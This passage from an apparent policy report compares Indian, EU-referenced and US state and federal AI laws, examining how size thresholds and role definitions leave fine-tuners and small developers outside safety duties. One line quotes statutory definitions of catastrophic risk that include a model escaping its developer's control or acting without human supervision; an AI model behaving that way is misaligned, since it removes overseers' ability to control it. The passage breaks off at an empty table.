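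Start-ups objected at once. One complaint in Tech Policy Press' *The Many Questions About India's New AI Advisory* was that only giant corporations could afford the testing and approval process. On 4 March the junior IT minister, Rajeev Chandrasekhar, replied on X that asking permission was "only for large platforms and will not apply to startups". He did not define the "significant platforms" the advisory was supposedly aimed at, according to the headline of Deccan Herald's *AI advisory not aimed at startups, says minister without clarifying term*. The government exempted health and farming platforms around the same time, according to Inc42's *Amid Outcry From Startups, Centre Exempts Healthcare, Agri Platforms*.

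The ministry's official advisory still applied to everyone, so a start-up that wanted to rely on the exemption could cite only a social media post.

On 15 March the ministry replaced the advisory. According to Lexplosion's *MEITY publishes revised Advisory on deployment of AI models by intermediaries*, it dropped the need for permission and the report, but kept the labels, the warnings to users and the identifiers. It also extended the advisory to cover further development on unreliable models as well as the models themselves, in wording quoted in Inc42's *IT Ministry Removes Approval Need For New AI Models Rollout*. On paper, a start-up that fine-tuned such a model was now clearly covered, though it only had to label the result.

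Mondaq's *AI in the Spotlight* reports that the ministry sent this version to only eight of the largest services, including Facebook, YouTube, Microsoft and the Indian platform ShareChat. The text still referred to all intermediaries. If the report is right, the ministry distinguished between large and small firms through its choice of recipients.

### What the advisory could oblige anyone to do

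The exemption mattered even less because the advisory was probably not binding on anyone. Both ministers confirmed that compliance was voluntary, according to the law firm JSA (2024). CeRAI's *Beyond the AI Advisory* adds that the advisory lacked clear backing in the Information Technology (IT) Act of 2000, which it was supposed to apply. The ministry had made the advisory's status less clear by demanding compliance "with immediate effect" and warning of prosecution. But firms could already be prosecuted for breaking the IT Act or the rules made under it before the advisory, and the minister's post did not exempt start-ups from either.

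It is also unclear how far the IT Act's rules for intermediaries apply to AI developers. The Internet Governance Project notes that the rules do not explicitly include AI models. *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region* (Nadkarni, 2026) recounts that when a member of parliament asked in mid-2026 whether chatbots count as intermediaries, the government replied that it depends on the service and what the AI does. The security company might therefore fall outside these rules because of its role rather than its size.

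The Internet Governance Project also criticised singling out large platforms. Its example is Krutrim, an Indian rival to ChatGPT that launched shortly before the advisory and gave users many false answers, yet drew much less official attention than Gemini. The comparison shows that a newcomer's model can be as unreliable as Google's. But it is weak evidence for leakage. Krutrim's answers were wrong rather than dangerous, and Gemini may have drawn more attention because its answer was about the prime minister.

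If the original advisory had been binding and had included the minister's exemption, it would have been a clear case of a size exemption that lets risk through. A large platform would have needed permission to offer an untested open-weight model to the public, while a start-up could have offered the same model without it. India had a similar but non-binding arrangement from 4 to 15 March 2024.

### Guidelines, deepfake rules and a private bill

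India's other AI measures do not contain a general exemption for start-ups either. Nadkarni describes the AI Governance Guidelines of November 2025 as principle-based. A firm that ignores a principle does not break a law, so small firms need no exemption from the Guidelines. When the Guidelines were issued, the government still preferred to rely on existing laws wherever it could.

The rules on synthetic media, such as deepfakes, are binding. The government added them in February 2026 to its 2021 rules for intermediaries, which place extra duties on social media services with more than five million registered users in India. Under the new rules, these services must also ask users to declare AI-generated uploads, and must check the answers. The threshold measures a service's reach, so a ten-person company with a very popular app could cross it. The basic duty to label synthetic content does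 not depend on the threshold.

The AI (Ethics and Accountability) Bill 2025 is a private member's bill, meaning an individual member of parliament proposed it without the government's backing. It has not become law, so no firm has duties under it.

Sector regulators may do more to reach small AI firms. According to Nadkarni's earlier column of the same name, India's central bank, the Reserve Bank of India, published draft guidance in June 2026 on how banks and other lenders should manage the risks of the models they use, including AI models bought from others. Under such guidance, a five-person start-up selling a credit-scoring tool would have no duty to the central bank, but lenders buying the tool would have to ask the start-up how it works and what could go wrong. The guidance would not cover the start-up's sales to other customers.

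### The AI law that India is planning

The government changed its mind about a separate AI law during 2026. In June, Vaishnaw said the country needed one because the IT Act came from a different world. In July, the ministry's top official announced that drafting would begin. IANS's *Govt coming out with paper on AI regulations next month* (2026) reports that on 8 October the minister promised a consultation paper within a month, focused on safety and deepfakes, and said industry would have to take primary responsibility for AI's risks. Two weeks later, in Hindustan Times' *Govt to issue consultation paper on a new AI law* (2026), Vaishnaw said the risks had become serious enough to call for a law.

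The consultation paper had not appeared by 6 December. Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026) reports the ministry's explanation and links the delay to worldwide concern about AI and encryption.

Only one published statement hints at how India will treat start-ups, and it is weak evidence. *Govt body plans legal framework for AI companies* (Aryan, 2026) reports that an unnamed official said in April that the framework would apply to all companies offering AI tools in India, including developers of small language models. This suggests a law without a size exemption, but the official spoke before drafting began and may have meant only that foreign companies would be covered. A law that applies to every company can also give small firms lighter duties, as the EU's does.

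The effect of a start-up exemption would depend on which risks the law ends up addressing. A small company can build a deepfake app cheaply on someone else's model, so exempting start-ups from deepfake rules would leave out many of the likely offenders. Few start-ups can afford to train an advanced model, so exempting them from duties on the original developers would free few firms. The effect is harder to judge for duties on fine-tuning such a model, which can be done cheaply.

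Indian start-ups may not even have to pay for the computing they use for fine-tuning. Nadkarni reports that the government has approved 9.3 million hours of computing on AI chips for 237 projects, an average of about 39,000 hours each. The security company's fine-tuning took about 29 hours, as worked out in the previous section. Grant sizes will vary widely, because a few projects are building their own models, but a typical grant would cover a great deal of fine-tuning. As a safeguard, the government could require recipients to test their models, whether or not the law exempts start-ups.

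### Exemption by notice and exemption by threshold

The EU writes its size limits into law, so a firm with 240 employees can check its accounts against the definition and know whether it qualifies. A government can't change the answer for one company. In India, the same firm would have to wait for the government to publish a notice. In December 2026, it can't know whether it will be exempt when the privacy duties start in May 2027, so it has to prepare for the full Act or risk not being ready to comply.

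Section 17(3) also relies on official status rather than staff numbers or revenue. A "startup" is a company or partnership incorporated in India that the government has recognised as one, under criteria that exclude businesses formed by splitting up an existing one. A freelancer must form a company or partnership to qualify. A six-person firm in Singapore does not qualify, although the Act covers it if it offers services to people in India. The government could exempt either as another class of firm, and the section does not stop it from exempting a large company.

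This flexibility could make an exemption safer. The EU would have to pass new legislation to exclude the 200-person AI lab in the previous section from its definition of a small firm. An Indian government with a similar power under an AI law could refuse to exempt start-ups that work on cyberattacks or biology, and could act within days if it learned of a new danger. However, it would need to know what those start-ups were doing, and it would know least about firms with no duty to report. As it stands, Section 17(3) would be a poor model for such a power, because it requires the government to consider the amount and kind of personal data a firm processes, but not what the firm's models can do.

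Officials can use this flexibility to do favours. Section 17(3) lets the government exempt a single named company, and the government also funds AI start-ups and wants them to succeed. The Act does require a notice in the official gazette, where competitors and journalists can see who has benefited. In March 2024 the minister announced the exemption in a post on X, without saying which firms counted as start-ups.

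## US laws on the developers of the largest models

California, New York and Illinois each have a law on the companies that train the most advanced AI models. All three statutes set a size threshold, as EU law does, and they share most of their definitions. Only California's SB 53 is in force. New York's RAISE Act, amended in March 2026 to follow California's law more closely, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois's SB 315, which the governor signed on 6 July 2026, also takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

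The laws are about catastrophic risk, which they define as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must have done one of three things:

- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime, such as murder or theft, without meaningful human supervision;
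- escaped the control of its developer or user.

None of these descriptions covers a human hacker who uses a model as an assistant, however much damage the hacker does. The state laws therefore leave out part of the risk this report covers, whatever the size of the company.

### Compute first, then revenue

New York and Illinois use the same two tests as SB 53. A company is a frontier developer if it has trained, or started to train, a foundation model with more than 10^26 FLOP. It is a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates also had combined gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Revenue from any business counts, so a carmaker with revenue above that threshold would be a large frontier developer as soon as it started training such a model. Because the test uses the previous year's revenue, a lab whose revenue rose from $300 million in 2026 to $3 billion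 in 2027 would not count as large until January 2028.

New York has no cost test, although some descriptions of RAISE include a third condition, that the computing for the model must have cost more than $100 million. The figure comes from the original bill, which had both a compute test and a cost test, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) repeals that version and defines a frontier model by compute alone.

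The difference is small now but would have grown. With the rounded chip speed and price from the EU example, training with 10^26 FLOP takes about 69 million chip-hours and costs about $140 million, so a model that met the compute test would usually have met the cost test too. If prices fell by a third, the same training would cost about $93 million, too little to meet the cost test, and the developer would have had no duties under the original bill.

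Under the current laws, falling compute prices will instead turn more companies with little revenue into frontier developers, because the threshold stays at 10^26 FLOP. The requirements for frontier developers that are not large will therefore matter more.

### Duties above and below $500 million

The table compares the three statutes. The Illinois entries follow the version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* that the state senate passed.

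| Duty | Who has it | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish basic facts about a new or substantially modified model, such as its intended uses | All frontier developers | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Report critical safety incidents to the state | All frontier developers | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |
| Make no materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk | All frontier developers | Yes | Yes | Yes |
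| Not silence or punish safety staff who report serious dangers | All frontier developers | Yes | No | Yes |
| Write, publish and follow a safety framework | Large only | Yes | Yes | From 2028 |
| Publish summaries of risk assessments with each new model | Large only | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Send the state regular summaries of risks from the company's own use of its models | Large only | Yes | Yes | Yes |
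| Give safety staff an anonymous internal channel | Large only | Yes | No | Yes |
| File a statement of ownership and contacts, and help pay for the regulator | Large only | No | Every two years | Every year |
| Hire an independent auditor every year | Large only | No | No | From 2028 |

All three laws centre on a safety framework, in which a large developer sets out how it decides whether a model has dangerous capabilities, what it does about them, how it protects unreleased weights from theft and how it uses outside assessors. The developer chooses the framework's content but must then follow it. A smaller frontier developer does not need a framework and can release a model after publishing little more than the model's release date, languages, intended uses and terms.

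The duties that remain for smaller frontier developers are also close to an exemption, because the main penalty clauses apply only to large developers. A large developer that fails to report an incident risks a fine of up to $1 million, or up to $3 million for later violations in New York and Illinois. A frontier developer with revenue of $400 million that hides the same incident breaks the law too, but the statute sets no fine for it.

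In California, other remedies may fill part of the gap. An employee can sue a frontier developer of any size for retaliation, and a court can award the employee's legal fees. The attorney general might also try using the state's general law against unlawful business practices. New York's law has no whistleblower section and bars private lawsuits under the Act, so a smaller frontier developer there has less reason to fear breaking it.

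The revenue threshold could let risk through most directly when a smaller frontier developer releases its model's weights. "Deploying" a model includes making it available for others to modify, so a large developer's framework has to address the foreseeable catastrophic risks of letting others fine-tune its model. A developer with revenue of $400 million could release an equally capable model without writing any assessment, purely because of its size, and the capability would then be available to every firm further down the chain.

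The state laws would not necessarily stop the large developer from doing the same thing, because none of them sets a level of risk at which a company must withhold a model. A large developer must publish its own limits and faces a fine if it breaks them, so outsiders can object and the attorney general can enforce the limits. The size threshold exempts smaller developers from these requirements.

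Some gaps do not depend on a company's size. The theft of a frontier model's weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury, so even the largest company may not have to report the theft while the weights circulate. New York's Act also expressly allows a large developer to argue that someone else was responsible for a harm. After a disaster involving a fine-tuned model, that party could well be the fine-tuner, which had no duties under the Act.

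### From the cost of a model to the revenue of a company

California's first attempt at such a law, SB 1047 of 2024, would have covered models whose training took more than 10^26 FLOP and cost more than $100 million, regardless of the size of the company. Fine-tuning a covered model had a separate threshold of 3 × 10^25 FLOP and $10 million. A start-up with no revenue would have had the same duties as Google if it spent as much on training.

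The fine-tuning threshold directly addressed the problem of downstream developers, although only a very large modification would have reached it. At the round prices above, 3 × 10^25 FLOP costs about $42 million, so the compute figure would have been the effective limit. The $10 million figure would have mattered only after prices fell by about three-quarters. The twelve-person security company would have been far below both figures.

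Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, partly because he thought smaller, specialised models could be just as dangerous as the expensive ones it covered. The next bill, SB 53, nevertheless did more to spare small companies. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, rebuilt SB 53 around transparency in July 2025, following the report that Bommasani and colleagues wrote for the governor. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* describes a bill that would apply only to large developers of frontier models.

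An earlier version of SB 53 set the revenue threshold at $100 million, but legislators raised it to $500 million before the bill passed. A company that trains a frontier model and has $300 million in annual revenue would have needed a safety framework under the lower threshold but does not need one now.

The legislature found that models from smaller companies may one day need a law of their own, and it created a review process that could show when they do. Under the text that AGORA reproduces, California's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year and recommend changes, starting by 1 January 2027. It must check that "large frontier developer" still means a "well-resourced" one. A lab with billions of dollars from investors and few customers is well resourced by ordinary standards, so the department could recommend adding a test based on spending. It must also consider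 whether a company can tell in advance that a definition covers it, and whether outsiders can check. The department's recommendations take effect only if the legislature changes the law.

Yearly reports suggesting updates will also begin in New York in 2028 and in Illinois in 2029. New York's regulator can separately consider further reporting and publication requirements, and the Act does not limit this power to large developers. The regulator could use it to get more information from smaller frontier developers without a new law, but probably not from companies that are not frontier developers.

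### Whether a fine-tuner inherits the original compute

All three laws leave some doubt about who counts as a frontier developer when one company modifies another's model. The total for the 10^26 test includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) or other material modification that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model".

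A company clearly can't avoid the rule by splitting up its own training. If a lab uses 8 × 10^25 FLOP to train a model and another 4 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning, the total is 1.2 × 10^26 and the model is a frontier model. But the sentence doesn't limit the "preceding" model to one that the same company trained.

Suppose the security company uses 10^20 FLOP to fine-tune a model that another company trained with 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP. Its own share is less than a millionth of the total. If the original run counts towards the security company's total, that total is over the threshold and the twelve-person company may be a frontier developer. It would then have to publish a report on the model, watch for critical safety incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. If the bank with 200,000 employees did the same fine-tuning, its revenue would make it a large frontier developer,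 and it would also have to write a safety framework and, in Illinois, hire an auditor.

The wording of the California and New York laws points against this result. Both define a frontier developer as a person who trained a frontier model and who "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to meet the threshold. The security company used 10^20 FLOP, and someone else used the rest. It could be argued that the company still qualifies, because the definition refers back to the compute rule, which includes the original run. But that reading somewhat strains the word "used", since another company paid for and ran the original training, possibly years earlier.

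California's statute also shows that the legislature wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. The legislature told the Department of Technology to keep the term "frontier developer" for companies that are "themselves at the frontier". A firm that spends a few dollars on fine-tuning is not at the frontier in any useful sense, so a court would probably read the law narrowly and leave the security company out.

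The Illinois law is harder to interpret. The version that left the senate defines a frontier developer as a person who trains a frontier model "using computing power that meets the technical specifications" in the definition of such a model. It omits the words about what the person has used, so it is easier to argue that the test is the total computing power behind the model. The three laws are similar in every other respect, which suggests that Illinois did not intend to cover thousands of fine-tuners, but its wording does less to exclude them.

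The narrow reading leaves a gap of its own. If one company trains an open-weight model with 9 × 10^25 FLOP, just below the compute threshold, and an unrelated company adds 2 × 10^25, the total is 1.1 × 10^26. The result may well be a frontier model, but neither company used enough compute to be a frontier developer. At the round prices above, the second company's training would cost about $28 million. A firm of any size could do this, so the problem is with the test of role, not the size threshold. The EU's one-third rule would not make the second company a model provider either, because one-third of the original model's compute is 3 × 10^25 FLOP.

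New York's regulator could settle the question, since it may make rules to implement the Act. In California, the first answer may come from the department's review, or from a company that asks its lawyers whether fine-tuning the newest models is legally safe. The cautious course takes little work for a small company, because the report on the model is short, but a large company that took it would need a complete safety framework.

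### A federal bill that counts spending

In Congress, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced a bill on 23 July 2026 that measures size differently. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) also starts from 10^26 FLOP, but then looks at revenue and spending together:

| Class | Revenue over the past 36 months | Spending on AI development over the past 36 months |
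|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum | No minimum |
| Large frontier developer | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion |
| Very large frontier developer | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion |

A company must meet both figures in the same row, and its affiliates' revenue and spending count too. Both figures cover three years, so $50 million in revenue averages about $17 million a year, a thirtieth of the states' threshold. Spending includes training, fine-tuning, security and evaluation, however the company accounts for it.

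The sponsors' earlier discussion draft, from June 2026, was closer to the states' approach. It defined large developers as those with more than $500 million in revenue, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

Spending is a better sign than revenue of how capable a company's models may be, because it pays for the chips and researchers that produce the capability. A lab can also spend for years before it sells anything, and may use a dangerous model internally before any customer sees it. A lab with 150 staff might spend $1.5 billion of investors' money over three years and sell $60 million worth of services. California's law would not count it as large until its revenue passed $500 million in a single year, but the federal bill already would. The bill's low revenue threshold would still exclude a lab with no sales, whatever it spends.

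A spending test can also leave out companies that a revenue test covers. A carmaker with $80 billion in annual revenue that spent $600 million on AI over three years, and trained one frontier model with it, would be a large frontier developer in all three states but an ordinary one under the federal bill. That may be reasonable if its model is less capable than those of the leading labs, but the carmaker could almost certainly afford a safety framework.

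The spending test is also slightly harder to apply. A company knows its revenue from its accounts, but it has to decide which salaries, buildings and chips are "attributable" to AI development. However, the bill tests each company at the start of every month, while the states wait for the calendar year to end. A lab that crosses the threshold would have at least 90 days to publish its framework and arrange an audit.

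### Federal duties for frontier developers of every size

Like the state laws, the bill would require every frontier developer to publish a report on each new model and to report critical safety incidents. Its deadline for reporting incidents is 72 hours. It differs on fines, because any frontier developer that broke these rules could face up to $1 million per violation, with each day counting as a separate violation. A company with revenue of $10 million would therefore risk larger fines under the federal bill than under all three state laws.

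It would also have more to report. The theft of a model's weights would count as an incident even if no one got hurt. Catastrophic risk, as federally defined, includes help with developing or releasing a "cyber weapon", so the definition could cover a model that assists human hackers as well as one that attacks on its own.

The bill's strongest power also has no revenue or spending threshold. The Secretary of Commerce could order any frontier developer to suspend or restrict a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days in most cases, and a renewable final order 90 days. Violations could cost $10 million a day, and wilful ones could lead to prison.

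Such an order would normally extend to fine-tuned versions of the model and to later models trained in substantial part on its outputs. This is the only provision in the four texts that clearly covers dangerous capabilities passed on to derived models. But it would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knew of the order and acted together with them. The security company downloaded the weights a month earlier and has had no dealings with the developer since, so it could argue that it is none of these.

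Large developers would have to publish a safety framework that meets federal minimum requirements, register, and hire a yearly auditor to check that they follow it. Very large ones would also need a government-licensed organisation to judge at least every six months whether their safeguards are good enough. This second review could find a framework inadequate even if the auditor had confirmed that the company follows it. A company that spent $9 billion on AI in three years would not need the second review.

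The bill shares Illinois's loose wording on who counts as a frontier developer. If a court counted the computing power from the original training run toward a fine-tuner's total, the security company could face daily fines for failing to publish a report it didn't know it had to write. The sponsors could remove this risk with a short amendment that, for example, counts only the computing power the company itself used.

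### What the bill would do to state laws

Under the bill, states could no longer "adopt or enforce" rules that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. The targets include SB 53, RAISE and SB 315, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026). The bill's wording is less clear. "Enforce" suggests that states could not apply such laws even if they already exist, but a company might have trouble showing that a duty dating from 2025 is "new". California's and Illinois's whistleblower protections would probably survive because they fall outside all three areas.

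States would keep their general laws, their rules on how companies use AI, and their laws protecting children. But the ban on new obligations applies to anyone who builds, trains or owns an AI model, not just to frontier developers. If California acted on its finding about smaller companies and required fine-tuners to publish safety tests for catastrophic risks, the federal law would block that requirement, even though federal law placed no such duty on them.

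The bill would let a new Under Secretary of Commerce raise the thresholds for compute, revenue and spending, but not lower them. The stated aim of this power is to cover the developers whose activities present catastrophic risk and leave out the rest. If such risks began to come from smaller developers, only Congress could extend the duties to them. This is the bill's weakest point as a safeguard against leakage, and it offsets much of the benefit of the spending test.

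The bill has not become law. LegiScan's *US HB9925* showed it pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September 2026. That month, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that none of the AI bills cleared over the summer had reached the House floor. Unless Congress passes the bill before the current term ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in a Congress with Democratic majorities in both houses. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects state laws to keep differing but thinks the election could bring a federal standard. For now, the $500 million threshold determines which frontier developers have the heavier duties.

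## US state laws on firms that deploy AI

States also regulate firms that use AI or offer it to the public, many of which are small. SB 53 and its counterparts do not apply to a rental agency that screens tenants with software or a five-person company with a chatbot app, because neither trains frontier models. A size exemption in a law on AI deployment can therefore cover far more firms than one in a law on frontier developers.

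In May 2024, Colorado passed the first broad US law on firms that deploy AI, which included a firm-size exemption. The state replaced it two years later, before any of its duties applied, with a law that has no such exemption.

### The exemption for deployers with fewer than 50 staff

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) covered AI systems that make, or are a substantial factor in making, a "consequential decision" about someone, which means a decision on jobs, education, loans, insurance, housing, health care, legal services or essential government services. The Act mainly addressed discrimination, for example based on age, race or disability.

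The Colorado General Assembly exempted some small deployers from having to run a risk management programme, post website notices and complete impact assessments. Other deployers had to repeat the assessments every year and within 90 days of a substantial modification.

An exempt deployer still had to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination and tell people about the system before using it on them. After an unfavourable decision, it had to give reasons, let the person correct wrong data and offer an appeal. If it discovered that the system had discriminated, it had 90 days to tell the attorney general.

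The exemption had five conditions, which the deployer had to meet for as long as it used the system:

1. It had fewer than 50 full-time-equivalent employees.
2. It did not train the system on its own data.
3. It used the system only for purposes that the developer had disclosed.
4. Any learning the system did after the sale drew on other people's data.
5. It showed consumers any comparable impact assessment that the developer had given it.

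The condition on training matters most for firms that fine-tune a tool. Suppose an employer with 30 staff buys a tool that ranks job applicants. The vendor's test results apply as long as the employer uses the tool as sold. But if the employer fine-tunes it on ten years of its own hiring decisions, the tool may learn to prefer the kind of person the employer used to hire, and those results no longer apply. Only the employer can assess the new version, and losing the exemption would have required it to do so. The Act refers only to training, but the compliance vendor TrustArc reads the condition as covering fine-tuning too.

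The condition depended on whose data the employer used, so fine-tuning on a purchased dataset would not have broken it. But fine-tuning might have made the employer a developer, because the Act counted as a developer anyone who deliberately changed a system in a way that created a new, foreseeable risk of discrimination. Developers had no size exemption, so a five-person company selling a fine-tuned ranking tool would have owed its customers the same documentation as a large vendor.

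The fifth condition was weaker than it looks, because the deployer had to pass on an assessment only if the vendor had supplied one, and the vendor only had to supply the information needed to make one. A 30-person employer could therefore have used a tool whose effect on its own applicants nobody had assessed, while an employer with 60 staff would have had to assess the tool solely because it was larger.

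### Whether the 2026 Act exempts small firms

Businesses objected to the 2024 Act from the start, and the governor and attorney general asked for changes. The Colorado General Assembly's *SB25-318* (2025) proposed, among other things, to broaden the exemption for small deployers. In April 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the Act, and the US Department of Justice sought to join the case on xAI's side. The legislature passed a replacement, SB 26-189, on 12 May, and the governor signed it two days later. It applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027.

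Published summaries disagree on whether Colorado's new Act exempts small firms. The law firm Alston & Bird (2026) reports that it has no carve-out for small deployers. LawFuel, a legal trade site, reports in *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act* (2026) that organisations with 40 or fewer employees are exempt, but tells readers to check the enrolled bill.

Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) defines a deployer as any "person doing business in Colorado" that deploys a covered system, and none of the exceptions depends on a firm's staff numbers or revenue. The enrolled bill therefore supports Alston & Bird's reading.

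### What small firms gained and lost

The table compares the main duties of deployers under the two Acts.

| Duty | 2024 Act, not exempt | 2024 Act, exempt small firm | 2026 Act, any size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take reasonable care to prevent discrimination | Yes | Yes | No |
| Run a risk management programme | Yes | No | No |
| Assess each system's impact | Yes | No | No |
| Publish a website statement on systems and risks | Yes | No | No |
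| Report discovered discrimination to the attorney general | Yes | Yes | No |
| Tell people before using the system on them | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Explain an unfavourable decision | Yes | Yes | Yes, within 30 days |
| Let people correct wrong data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Offer human review | If technically feasible | If technically feasible | If commercially reasonable |
| Keep records for three years | Of impact assessments | No | Of compliance generally |

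The legislature abolished for everyone the three duties from which small deployers had been exempt, so the old exemption no longer had a purpose. A 20-person employer that met all five conditions has fewer duties now than it would have had under the 2024 Act. It no longer owes reasonable care under the Act or has to report discrimination, and its main new duty is to keep records. Larger deployers benefited even more because they were also relieved of the three abolished duties.

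The words "commercially reasonable" may also give small firms unofficial relief. A company of four might be able to argue that it has nobody to review a rejected application, which would be a hard argument for a company with 5,000 staff to make.

The Act imposes lighter duties but covers more kinds of business. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) reports that the Act drops earlier exemptions for banks, credit unions and firms that follow federal agency standards. Health-care providers covered by the federal health privacy law remain largely exempt, except when they hire staff or decide on financial help for patients. A hospital group with 30,000 employees therefore has fewer duties towards its patients than a two-person letting agency has towards prospective tenants.

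Lawyers disagree about whether the 2026 Act also covers more AI tools than the 2024 Act. Goodwin thinks it probably does, because an output now only has to be more than a trivial factor in a decision, rather than a "substantial" one. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) describes the scope as significantly narrower and points to the routine tools and low-stakes uses that the Act leaves out. The definitions support Goodwin's argument less than the word "substantial" suggests, because a substantial factor only had to assist in a decision and be capable of changing the outcome, while the 2026 Act requires the output to actually affect the outcome.

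The attorney general's rules could widen the scope again. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, a letter for the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, Crenshaw (2026) objects to a draft rule. The rule would count an output as influencing a decision if the decision-maker had looked at it and the outcome was consistent with it. The deployer could rebut this, for instance by showing that the reviewer had independently examined substantial information. A small firm that keeps few notes would find that difficult.

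### Fine-tuners under the 2026 Act

The new Act removes the exemption along with its condition on a firm's own data, and does not replace that condition. A change to a system now counts as a substantial modification only if it alters the system's intended use, whereas under the 2024 Act it had to create a new risk of discrimination.

The 30-person employer that fine-tunes its ranking tool still uses it to rank applicants, so legally it has not substantially modified the tool. It is also not a developer, because it uses the fine-tuned tool only internally. It must tell applicants about the tool and explain rejections, but it does not have to test whether fine-tuning made the tool less fair. An employer with 30,000 staff wouldn't have to either, so the gap comes from how the Act defines a firm's role.

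A firm that changes a system's purpose takes on a developer's duties. If a small company turns a general-purpose chatbot into a tool for deciding on loans and sells it to lenders, it must give them documentation on the tool's uses, training data and known limits. An earlier developer no longer has these duties once another firm changes the system's use, but only if the two are unaffiliated, so a large vendor can't shed its duties by having a subsidiary make the change.

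Existing discrimination law still applies to everyone, and the new Act divides liability between developers and deployers in proportion to their fault. It also voids contracts that make one party cover the other's liability for the other's own discrimination. Goodwin expects these rules to push firms back towards the testing that the Act no longer requires. That seems more likely for a vendor with hundreds of customers than for a small employer without a lawyer.

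Enforcement will probably be light at first. Only the attorney general can enforce the Act's duties. Until 2030, the attorney general must usually give a firm 60 days to correct a fixable violation, unless the firm broke the law knowingly or repeatedly. According to Crenshaw, the attorney general's department plans to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while firms adjust. The court in the xAI case had also barred enforcement of the 2024 Act, or any replacement passed that session, until two weeks after ruling on xAI's request for an injunction.

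Neither Colorado Act addresses dangerous capabilities. Both mainly concern decisions about individuals, and the 2026 Act expressly excludes activities relating to cybersecurity technology. The twelve-person security company could fine-tune a model to find software flaws with no duties under either Act. The old exemption could have allowed some unfair decisions, but it did not affect who could get help with a cyberattack.

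### California's threshold for automated decisions

California's privacy regulator has written rules on the same kinds of decision, also effective from 1 January 2027, and these do leave out small firms. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, explains that they apply only to businesses covered by the state's main privacy law. A business is covered if it meets any one of three tests:

- annual revenue above roughly $28 million;
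- personal information on at least 100,000 consumers or households a year;
- more than half its revenue from selling or sharing personal information.

A hypothetical employer has 20 staff, $5 million in revenue and a few thousand job applicants a year, and its software rejects applicants without anyone looking at them. It has no duties under California's rules. If its revenue were $30 million, it would have to notify applicants and generally let them either opt out of the automated process or appeal to a person who can overturn the result. At either revenue, it would have to give applicants in Colorado a notice, an explanation and, where commercially reasonable, a human review.

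The second test covers even a five-person firm, however little it earns, if its loan app handles 100,000 people's data. This makes sense because a faulty app harms more people when it has more users.

Large companies can also avoid California's rules, which apply only when software substantially replaces human judgement. A bank falls outside them, whatever its revenue, if a trained employee reviews each output along with other relevant information and can change the decision. Colorado's Act can still apply to that bank, because it also covers tools that only guide or assist a decision.

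Like Colorado's Acts, the California rules cover decisions about people, such as who gets a job or a loan. A firm below the thresholds may treat applicants unfairly without having to explain its decisions, but the exemption does not release a dangerous capability.

### Companion chatbots

Laws on companion chatbots regulate the company that offers the chatbot to users. California's SB 243, passed in 2025, defines an operator as anyone who makes a companion chatbot platform available to a user in the state, and it sets no minimum size. Operators must have a protocol for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts, and they have extra duties towards users they know to be minors. People harmed by a violation can sue.

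The Colorado General Assembly's *Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Operator Requirements* (2026), passed in May 2026, covers AI services that are open to the public and mainly simulate human conversation. An operator can be an individual or a corporation. According to a fiscal note from the Colorado General Assembly (2026), from January 2027 operators must estimate users' ages, tell minors that they are talking to an AI, have a suicide protocol and report every year. Operators need only use commercially reasonable or generally accepted methods to check ages, so a small operator does not have to build its own technology.

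These laws place duties on the firms that deploy AI, whereas SB 53 places them on developers. If a five-person company runs a companion app on another company's model, the five-person company is the operator under SB 243. Supplying the model does not by itself make the developer an operator of that app. A size exemption would be especially risky in such a law, because the exempt firm might be the only one with a duty to the app's users. Even without an exemption, regulators may overlook small operators. The fiscal note for Colorado's law, for example, budgets no extra money or staff.

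These laws target self-harm, deception and the exploitation of children. An operator could meet every duty described here and still offer adults a chatbot that gives expert advice on making a biological weapon.

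## Sample firms and spin-offs under each law

The table applies the EU, Indian and US state rules to four invented firms. The first is the twelve-person security company, which fine-tunes an open-weight model to find software flaws. The second has 20 staff and sells a companion app that runs on a large lab's model. The third is a 150-person lab with ample investor funding but no revenue, which has trained a model using 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP. The fourth is a 40-person subsidiary to which a large lab has moved a model trained with the same amount of compute. The words in brackets give the reason a duty applies or does not apply.

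| Firm | EU | India | US states |
|---|---|---|---|
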